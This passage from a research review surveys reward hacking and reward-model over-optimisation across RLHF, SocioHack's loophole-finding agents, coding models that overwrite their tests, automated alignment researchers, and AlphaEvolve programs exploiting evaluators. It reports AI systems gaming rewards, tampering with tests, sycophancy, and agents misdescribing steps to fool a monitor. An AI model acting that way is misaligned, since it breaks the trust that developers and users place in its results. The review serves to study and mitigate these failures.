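Raters can also miss a visible fault if it is rare, because they watch only a sample of rollouts. If the agent misbehaves in one episode out of 50, a rater who watches one video of it has a 2% chance of seeing the fault, and one who watches 20 has a 33% chance. A 95% chance would require about 150 videos. ICPL's volunteers watched six agents in every round, so they would have needed to watch about 900 videos a round. A program can measure contact force or count unusual events in every rollout, but it can detect only faults that somebody has already defined.

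## Reward models retrained between rounds

A reward model can score every rollout, including those nobody watches. It learns from a limited number of human comparisons and then applies what it has learned to everything the agent does. But its scores are dependable only for behaviour like that in the comparisons, and an agent that trains on them soon behaves differently. Developers therefore repeat a cycle:

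1. People compare pairs of outputs from the current policy.
2. A network R learns to predict their choices. The usual formula is the one that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave their simulated judge, with the network's scores in place of the true returns.
3. The policy trains to raise its score under R, often with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.
4. People compare pairs of outputs from the new policy, and the developers retrain R.

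For language models, this cycle is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). Each output is an answer to a prompt, and an exploit may be as simple as padding the answer because R gives longer answers higher rewards.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues retrained the reward model continuously while the agent learned. People saw two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and the agent trained on the latest version of the reward model. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed.

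Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots over and over. They explain that the agent's behaviour had moved away from the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably showed far more lost points than won ones. With only 3,300 comparisons collected throughout training, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the real score.

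In these Pong experiments, a program that knew the score made the comparisons, and each condition had only three runs. The experiments compared agents that had fresh comparisons from the start with agents that never had them. They show that fresh comparisons can prevent the endless rallies, but not whether they would correct an agent that had already learned to play that way.

### How true quality rises and then falls

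Measuring how far a policy can optimise a fixed reward model before its true quality suffers would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against these smaller models. Because the gold model defines the true reward in this set-up, they could follow the true score throughout training.

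They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the original policy was. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. With d for its square root, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

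where the original policy scores 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd*, and is back at 0 at 2.7 times that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and the whole gain is gone when the divergence reaches 148. The score under the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

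The same rise and fall occurs without reinforcement learning, when the reward model is used to pick the best of n answers from a fixed policy. The formula is then d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues fitted it to values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

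Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer is the better one in every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers that are too long. Fresh comparisons can correct this error because they include the overlong answers. Simple noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean higher true quality on average, though the gain in quality would be smaller than the gain in score, as in the calculation for the best of 80 rewards.

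Larger reward models and more comparisons also reduced the problem. A penalty on the KL divergence did not improve the true score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, although this number grows with every round of retraining.

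Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model each time. Adding up the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round over the same distance. In the invented example, one round that goes as far as d = 12.2 ends with no gain, while four rounds of 3.05 each end at 6.8, nearly four times the best that a single round could do. The prediction is so favourable because it assumes that α and β never change, so that the fourth reward model can improve the policy as much as the first did. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left the test to others.

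### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four full rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters made the comparisons, and most of the reward models had 70 million. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used a similar set-up, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture fully, so the gold model should also be too complex for the smaller reward models to capture.

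Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Nearly every configuration had eight seeds. Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the cycle:

| Choice in each round | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest; a sample from every round; all of them | Using all of them did best |
| Reward for training the policy | The latest reward model; the average of all; the lowest score from any; one network with averaged weights | Little difference with the small reward models |
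| Where the policy starts | The original policy; a blend of earlier policies; the latest policy | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

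Keeping all the comparisons preserves old corrections and also gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the extra data alone could have helped a lot. Wolf and colleagues did not train a first-round reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which would have separated the two effects. However, reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those of the first round, so fresh comparisons seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

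The policy's starting point mattered just as much. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved in every round. Retraining the reward model did not undo what the policy had learned from earlier versions. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to long training, which makes a policy's answers less varied and so leaves fewer better answers for the new reward to reinforce. Blending the latest policy with earlier ones worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

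Restarting means the agent has to relearn in each round what it had learned in the last. Gao and colleagues' prediction is for rounds that each continue from the last and cover only a fraction of the total distance, so the experiment does not test the formula directly. Still, the shrinking gains suggest that α and β do not stay constant.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge. It has converged when a policy trained on reward model R produces outputs from which the developers would learn R again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, because a small change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

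The study reports gold scores but not which exploits the policies used. Its introduction raises the possibility that iterated RLHF keeps producing over-optimisation in different forms, which would be displacement. The scores can't show whether this happened, since the error remaining in the fourth round could have come from the first exploit or a new one. But any new exploits must have lowered the gold score by less than the old ones had, or the score would not have improved.

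### An auditor trained against an adversary

Ordinary retraining corrects the reward model only after the policy has found an exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for exploits beforehand and leaves the reward model unchanged. One language model, the hacker, is trained to score highly under the reward model while escaping detection by a second network, the auditor. The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine.

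To teach the auditor, the researchers need examples of exploits. They select answers from the hacker that score above the human-preferred answer to the same prompt, and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in another direction than the preferred answer's do. The hacker and the auditor improve in turn, and a store of earlier exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting them. A new policy then trains on the reward

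R × A^γ,

with γ = 2 or 3. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. In the experiments, genuine answers kept about 80% on average and exploits kept 5–7%.

Beigi and colleagues tested three exploits on three language models. They were sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and code gaming, in which the model tampers with the tests or hard-codes the expected outputs. The researchers also retrained the reward model once on the hacker's answers, to compare the auditor with ordinary retraining. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

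| Measure | Before RL | Original reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model undid 73% of the rise in sycophancy, 79% of the rise in length and 46% of the rise in code gaming. The auditor undid 93%, 92% and 73% of these rises, and reduced helpfulness much less. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But their experiment included only one round of retraining, so it does not compare the auditor with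 the repeated cycle that Wolf and colleagues studied.

The auditor is also a one-time fix, because the researchers freeze it before they train the final policy. They expect it to hold because it has already faced an adversary trying to escape it, but they report no search for new exploits against the finished combination of reward model and auditor. In one variant, the hacker trained directly on the combined reward and had a verified exploit yield of 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual hacker. The auditor was still learning at that stage, so this result is weak evidence of how the finished one would perform.

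Tests on exploits that the auditors had not trained on give a better indication of whether they would catch new ones. When comparing a genuine answer with a case of code gaming, an auditor trained on sycophancy rated the genuine answer higher 58% of the time, and an auditor trained on length did so 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the sycophancy auditor supervised training on code, gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The sycophancy and length auditors did transfer well to the exploit the other was trained on. An auditor may therefore catch a new exploit that resembles a known one, but miss most cases of a different kind.

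### Rebuilding the reward from the policy's behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a policy that has finished training and may already be exploiting its reward. Their method does not need the original reward model. It has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the reward. A network sees one answer from the trained policy and four from the original policy, and learns to give the trained policy's answer the highest score. Its scores then reflect what training changed.
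2. Split the score into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, turns the score into a sum of separate contributions.
3. Find the suspect features. The researchers take 100 to 500 answers known to be exploits and flag every feature whose average contribution on them is more than two standard deviations above normal.
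4. Train the policy again, with the flagged features removed from the reward, subtracted as a penalty or held below a limit. A simpler version fine-tunes the policy on its own best answers.

An engineer can then inspect and delete individual terms, as with a coded reward. The method flagged 22 features linked to needless length, in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

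Beigi and colleagues tested the method on reconstructed versions of five known reward models. The rank correlation between each original and its reconstruction ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. In the introduction, they also claim over 90% precision in detecting exploits, but the results do not include this figure. The results instead show how often an exploit would rank above an ordinary answer, which was 86–91% of the time.

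In a test with a known true reward, subtracting the suspect features raised the true score from 3.52 to 4.38 and narrowed the gap between the proxy and true scores from 1.86 to 0.41, so the proxy score must have fallen from 5.38 to 4.79. On another task, the repair reduced the share of harmless requests the policy refused from 23.4% to 8.2% without making it refuse fewer harmful ones. With InfoRM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, the true score was 3.95 and the policy refused 14.5% of harmless requests.

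The researchers do not report searching for new exploits after the repair. The true score rose, so no new exploit cancelled the gain, but the refusal figures could miss one because they measure only refusals. The method also needs examples of an exploit before it can start, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unexpected exploits.

### Why retraining looks better than rewriting code

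Wolf and colleagues' results look more favourable than most results for reward code, and part of the difference reflects a real advantage of retraining. Each new comparison concerns something the current policy did, and training adjusts the reward model to fit that comparison. A language model that revises code has to infer what went wrong from a summary, and the term it then writes may not fix the problem. Comparisons from earlier rounds can also stay in the data, whereas rewriting the code may remove an earlier fix.

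Retraining also had an easier problem in these experiments. The judge in Wolf and colleagues' study is the true reward, while Eureka's reviser relies on a task score that may omit much of what the designer wants. The first-round policies had collapsed, which left plenty of room for improvement. Learned rewards did worse than revised code on Yu and colleagues' running humanoid, and worse than preference-based reward repair in the tomato world.

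### What a simulated true reward leaves out

A gold model always gives the same score to the same output, and it is the same kind of network as the reward models trained on its scores. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the simulation unrepresentative. A small network may imitate a larger one more easily than it imitates people.

Christiano and colleagues compared human judges with simulated ones. On most simulated robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. They were more useful on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright posture. In the game Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. These results concern how well agents learned, and most come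 from a single run with human judges. The test that produced the endless rallies did not use human judges.

The policies in these simulations were also weak. Gao and colleagues did not expect theirs to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they caution that their formulas may fail for systems that can. Wolf and colleagues used an even smaller policy.

The simulation's most important omission is the difference between what judges choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model can't reproduce this failure, because whatever it prefers is correct by definition. If human judges were fooled in the same way each time, every new round of comparisons would reinforce the fake grasp, and the reward model would look more accurate as it learned to predict their choices.

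## Experiments that patch exploits and look for new ones

The gold scores of Wolf and colleagues could not separate old exploits from new ones. Doing so requires an experiment that records each exploit, closes it and continues training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) does this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. This experiment comes closer than any other to testing displacement directly.

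### Seventy-two rule systems and a growing list of patches

Each environment describes, in plain language, a set of rules such as an airline's ticket conditions or government purchasing regulations. It also gives the agent a role and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points. The agent is a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which writes a plan in free text. It is instructed to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes.

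A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, scores the plan by matching it to a hidden list of actions, applying hidden rules for how those actions change the simulated world, and adding up the points. If the plan exploits a loophole, Gemini also writes a sentence forbidding that exploit. This patch stays in the agent's prompt for all later rounds. A standard run has ten rounds of six plans each, with a training update after every round.

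The reward for a plan that respects all the patches is

R = η + q.

Here η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and q ranks the plan from 0 to 1 among the valid plans of its round. A plan that breaks a patch gets nothing.

Liu and colleagues based 32 of the environments on real regulations with loopholes that legislators, courts or companies had later closed. They removed the amendments, which let them check whether the agent rediscovered the loopholes. Another 20 environments contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are the same planted cases rewritten as fiction.

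### What ten rounds found

Recall is the share of real amendments that at least one of the agent's exploits matches, and precision is the share of exploits that match at least one amendment. On the historical environments, the trained agent reached a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%. The table compares the trained agent with the same model without training, using 60 plans in every case.

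| Method | Recall of first exploit | Recall of all exploits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 60 plans, no patches, no training | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Ten rounds with patches, no training | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Ten rounds with patches and training | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

These figures show that a model can find real loopholes while only trying to score well. They provide less evidence about displacement, because the first exploit in each environment comes before any patch and already accounts for nearly three quarters of the final recall. One plan can combine several loopholes, and in the airline environment a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. Everything the trained agent found after its first exploit added 17 points, while the untrained model added 20 points in a batch with no patches.

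In the middle row, patches without training led to fewer rediscovered loopholes than no patches, so a list of prohibitions does not by itself drive a model to new exploits. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training updates keep the model finding new ones. In the fictional environments, however, the trained agent had lower recall than the untrained batch (52.1% against 60.6%). The histories of the real regulations are also public, so the model may have known many of the loopholes beforehand.

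### A hundred rounds in five environments

The better evidence on displacement comes from five historical environments in which Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round of best score | Pass rate in last round | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
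| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Scores levelled off early in most environments, but the number of loopholes kept rising through all 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a persistent co-evolution of exploits and patches. In the drug-patent environment, the first patches came in the same order as two real reforms, of 2003 and 2013, and later patches resembled bills that legislators have proposed but not passed.

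The table may overcount loopholes. Liu and colleagues report that later, low-scoring plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed its wording to fit the patches. In those cases an old behaviour survived the patch, rather than being displaced by a new one. For their novelty figures, they discard a plan as a duplicate only if its text is very similar to an earlier one. If the table's counts rely on the same test, a thoroughly reworded exploit would count as new.

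The low pass rates are hard to interpret. A rate of 17% matches one success in six plans, so the second-to-last column is probably based on six plans per environment. If a plan fails by breaking a patch, the four zeros mean that the agent found no way around the listed patches in that round, but six plans are too few to show that no exploits remained. When every plan in a round earns zero, the training update is also zero, because it depends on differences in reward.

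Later exploits don't seem to score higher either. In the airline and credit-card environments, the best score came in the first or second of about 100 rounds. A regulator who cared about the size of the damage, and trusted the points to measure it, would see some progress even though the list of loopholes kept growing.

### How far the design builds displacement in

Each patch forbids some plans and leaves everything else unchanged. A plan therefore earns the same score before and after a patch, apart from chance variation in the simulator, and any plan allowed after 50 patches was also allowed after the first ten. Every exploit that the agent found in round 100 was already available in round 1. This means SocioHack can't show patches creating new exploits, as the pickup bonus did in the key puzzle. In terms of the earlier argument from finite failures, m is zero by construction, and the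 long runs suggest that n can be large. The experiment may make patching look more effective than it is in practice, since a real patch can also open a loophole.

The frozen scoring has the opposite effect, and probably contributes more to the result than any other feature of the design. SocioHack's patches add rules but leave the scoring unchanged. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing, but the outcomes that made the exploit attractive still earn points. In the key puzzle, the equivalent would be to keep the bonus of 0.2 per pickup and tell the agent not to drop the key and pick it up again. Any other way of collecting pickups would still earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues also say of their results that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function itself. They did not test such patches, so nobody knows how many of the later loopholes a repaired scoring rule would have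 prevented.

The extra 0.5 reward for beating the record matters less than it seems to. It explicitly rewards the agent for improving on its last exploit, and may well have sped up the search, but plans that fall short of the record can't earn it. The airline run set its record in round 0 and still produced 65 loopholes, so the bonus can't explain most of them. The ranking term q is a more plausible cause. It compares plans only with others from the same round, so a plan that scores 10 points can earn a reward of up to 1.5 even if the record is 10,000. The incentive to find exploits therefore doesn't weaken as they become less profitable.

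Honest plans may also have earned little reward. To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues had people read 64 plans and the actions Gemini had recorded for them. Gemini had recorded no action for 18 plans, which the paper describes as legitimate play that matches nothing in the hidden list. A plan without actions presumably changes nothing in the simulated world, so it can't earn much. If honest plans often have no recorded action, an agent whose exploit has just been patched can earn much only by finding another exploit.

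Using a language model as the simulator is a further weakness, since an agent can exploit the model's misreadings instead of the regulation. The checks on how it reads plans are fairly reassuring. Annotators accepted Gemini's list of actions in 89.8% of their 128 judgements, but where Gemini had recorded any action, both annotators accepted the list only 74% of the time. The annotators did not check the resulting scores. In a separate test, the model that matches exploits to amendments agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs.

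Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agent's language model could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they take this as evidence that the agent was not exploiting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is weak because training can reinforce whatever scores well, even if the model cannot predict the score when prompted.

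In the first of two further experiments that changed something other than the list of patches, Liu and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first exploit but hardly changed recall. Scaling the penalties changes the reward but doesn't repair it, because the penalties apply to bad outcomes such as a suspended account, and an exploit that avoids those outcomes earns as much reward as before.

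In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested standard ways of restraining training in three environments. Average recall was 0.70 without these defences and 0.57 with the most effective one, which made the model's plans less varied. If each environment has ten amendments, as the figures suggest, the difference is four amendments out of 30. Liu and colleagues caution that these negative results are evidence only about the defences they tried.

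### What "rebound" means in language-model training

Experiments with language models that learn to write code are closer to ordinary training, because the reward comes from a program's tests and a model can sometimes tamper with them. Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found substantially more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

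*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses "rebound" for a pattern within a single training run in which nobody patches anything, not for an exploit that returns after a fix. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

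1. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote new tests that their own programs failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and seldom succeeded.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that no program could fail, and this soon dominated training.

The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they gave the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never reached the third phase, but the weaker Llama still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. This made the third phase come sooner, and stricter limits made it come sooner still.

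This result is relevant to when displacement should occur, although it isn't itself displacement after a revision. When an exploit stopped earning reward, the agent switched to legitimate work only if that work earned reward. The same may be true in SocioHack, where some legitimate plans triggered no action at all. Auxiliary rewards may also have a further use here, since an agent that can make progress legitimately has less to gain from the next exploit.

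Wu and Tang then tried to suppress the cheating without taking away access to the tests. Their method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activations that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the work properly. During training, each attempt gets a score z for how strongly it shows this pattern compared with other attempts. If z is above zero, the method multiplies the reward by

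1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Wu and Tang's "discount" is a penalty at their setting of α = 2. At z = 1 the factor is about −0.46, so an attempt that earned the full 3.5 ends up with −1.6. This may explain why the share of cheating attempts fell so steeply, from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

The table shows how often the models cheated when they could overwrite the tests, and what share of problems they solved when they could not.

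| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open to tampering, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut pattern blocked while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the factor above | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
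| Tests protected during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The best remedy left a good deal of cheating. Protecting the tests, the simple repair in the last row, did far better, and models trained that way rarely cheated even when they later could. Wu and Tang acknowledge that protecting the tests is usually easier than their method, and they left the tests unprotected only to study the consequences. Their comparison still shows that removing the opportunity to cheat can work much better than penalising cheating. Penalising a monitored sign of misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide the sign while continuing to misbehave, which is why Wu and Tang give no extra reward to attempts with unusually low shortcut scores.

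*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models copied solutions that the environment had accidentally left within reach. They did this in 12.3% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, and in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files. In another part of the project, a language model had graded too leniently and the reward had collapsed. After the researchers tightened the checks and gave malformed actions a reward of zero, training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. This stability is encouraging but doesn't rule out exploits, because an agent with a reliable exploit can also earn a steady reward.

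### Effects beyond the exploit itself

Closing an exploit may not undo what the model learned from using it. Wu and Tang cite Denison and colleagues (2024) for evidence that hacking strategies can spread to other prompts and ways of testing. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) for evidence that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct behaves badly on unrelated tasks. A designer who checks only whether the tests can still be tampered with would miss both effects.

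Some remedies leave the exploit in place and try to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence inviting the exploit to the training prompt, then removes the sentence after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used the exploit almost every time during training and almost never once the sentence was gone, so the behaviour had become tied to the prompt. This does not establish whether other prompts that resemble the training sentence would also trigger it.

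*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a related idea. The researchers first trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that a model which later learned to hack would not draw wider conclusions about itself. They then trained the models on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the models could pass only by cheating. The models still developed emergent misalignment.

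### Automated researchers and ten failures

The most favourable evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had language models search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

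The agents could change the training method and the data, so this revision loop is broader than one that only rewrites a reward. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% mainly trained the model on example answers and 28% on pairs of better and worse answers. Few used reinforcement learning, because 30 minutes was too short for it.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

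c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three of its benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 90% on two and none on the third scores zero. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

The winning method against deception was designed to avoid displacement. The target model often repeated a falsehood if the user pressed it or had put the falsehood into the prompt. An agent pointed out that training the model to disregard such additions could also teach it to disregard harmless instructions. Its method therefore used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. The model learned to confirm the true statement and correct the false one. Further examples rewarded it for following ordinary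 formatting instructions. The method closed 82% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues used three tests that the agents had not optimised:

- A held-out benchmark measured the same failure in a new setting. The top method for each of the ten failures did better on it than the untrained model.
- In audits with a tool called Petri, one language model invented scenarios and talked to the trained model, and a judge rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The methods improved the ratings for almost every failure and length of conversation.
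- They applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmark carried over.

The audits are the cleanest of these tests, because Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, so much of the problem remained. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner, so the later improvements seem to have raised benchmark scores without any further gain in honesty that the audit could detect.

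The result depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked with only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but the change on two others was 2.0% and −11.9%. Three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark also made large gains on their own benchmark and, on average, almost none on the others. In these cases the loop improved the model's behaviour on the test without fixing the failure the test was meant to measure. Eureka uses a single task score, so it lacks the protection that several benchmarks provide.

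### The side effects

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. With the remaining methods, instruction-following scores still fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop lies within its margin of error, because the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. But if there were no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. Several of the runs share a baseline, so the results are not fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

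In the main experiment, each team watched one failure, so a fix that made another failure worse could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, that scored ten kinds of harm together, not including reward hacking. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. About a third of the methods tried on the smaller model, and more than half of those tried on the larger, improved all ten ratings. Small losses on single ratings were common, but significant ones were rare.

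Displacement also appeared when models refused more requests, including harmless ones, which is the easiest way to look safer on every rating. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it. The check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 on the combined measure but failed the check, while the best method that passed reached 21.6. Without the check, the loop would have selected the failing method and reported more than twice the improvement.

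An early test on a much stronger model suggests the same. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, within about 60 hours, raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence than the ten main runs because the test used the same audit to select the data and to measure the result, and because the models' developer ran it.

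### Why the two results can both be right

The results from SocioHack and the automated researchers seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in whether training for reward continues after the fix. In SocioHack, it continues after every patch, and a plan that gets around the patch earns more reward than one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues train a model to behave differently and then stop. They did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where finding a new exploit would be rewarded.

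Chen and colleagues also chose each held-out benchmark to measure the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had optimised. They distinguish, for example, between lying under pressure and lying on instruction, so a model that stopped doing the first and began doing the second could pass. The audits use new scenarios but test for the same mechanism.

In their experiment, it is the agents that write the fixes that look for weak points in the score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts and may have missed others. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Some agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or described a forbidden step in misleading terms. Only one of these attempts, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and none became a reported method.

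*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that honest agents could also mislead their developers. Much of alignment research involves tasks whose results are hard to judge, where an automated programme could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to failures that researchers can already measure.

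## Cases from practice

In practice, developers often notice a failure before anyone has a way to measure it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who encountered such failures over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. The participants were faculty members and senior researchers in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and some rarely wrote code.

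### Closing loopholes in AlphaEvolve

The mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs by evolution. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. Language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluation function scores every new version. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. The system doesn't learn a policy, but the evaluation function serves as the proxy reward. It is also the task score because the search has no other measure, so a person has to notice when a high score is undeserved.

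AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but the programs it generates determine what that function receives, and they often exploited this. In one participant's search, a program created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". Other programs got high scores by returning a type of value that the evaluation function did not expect.

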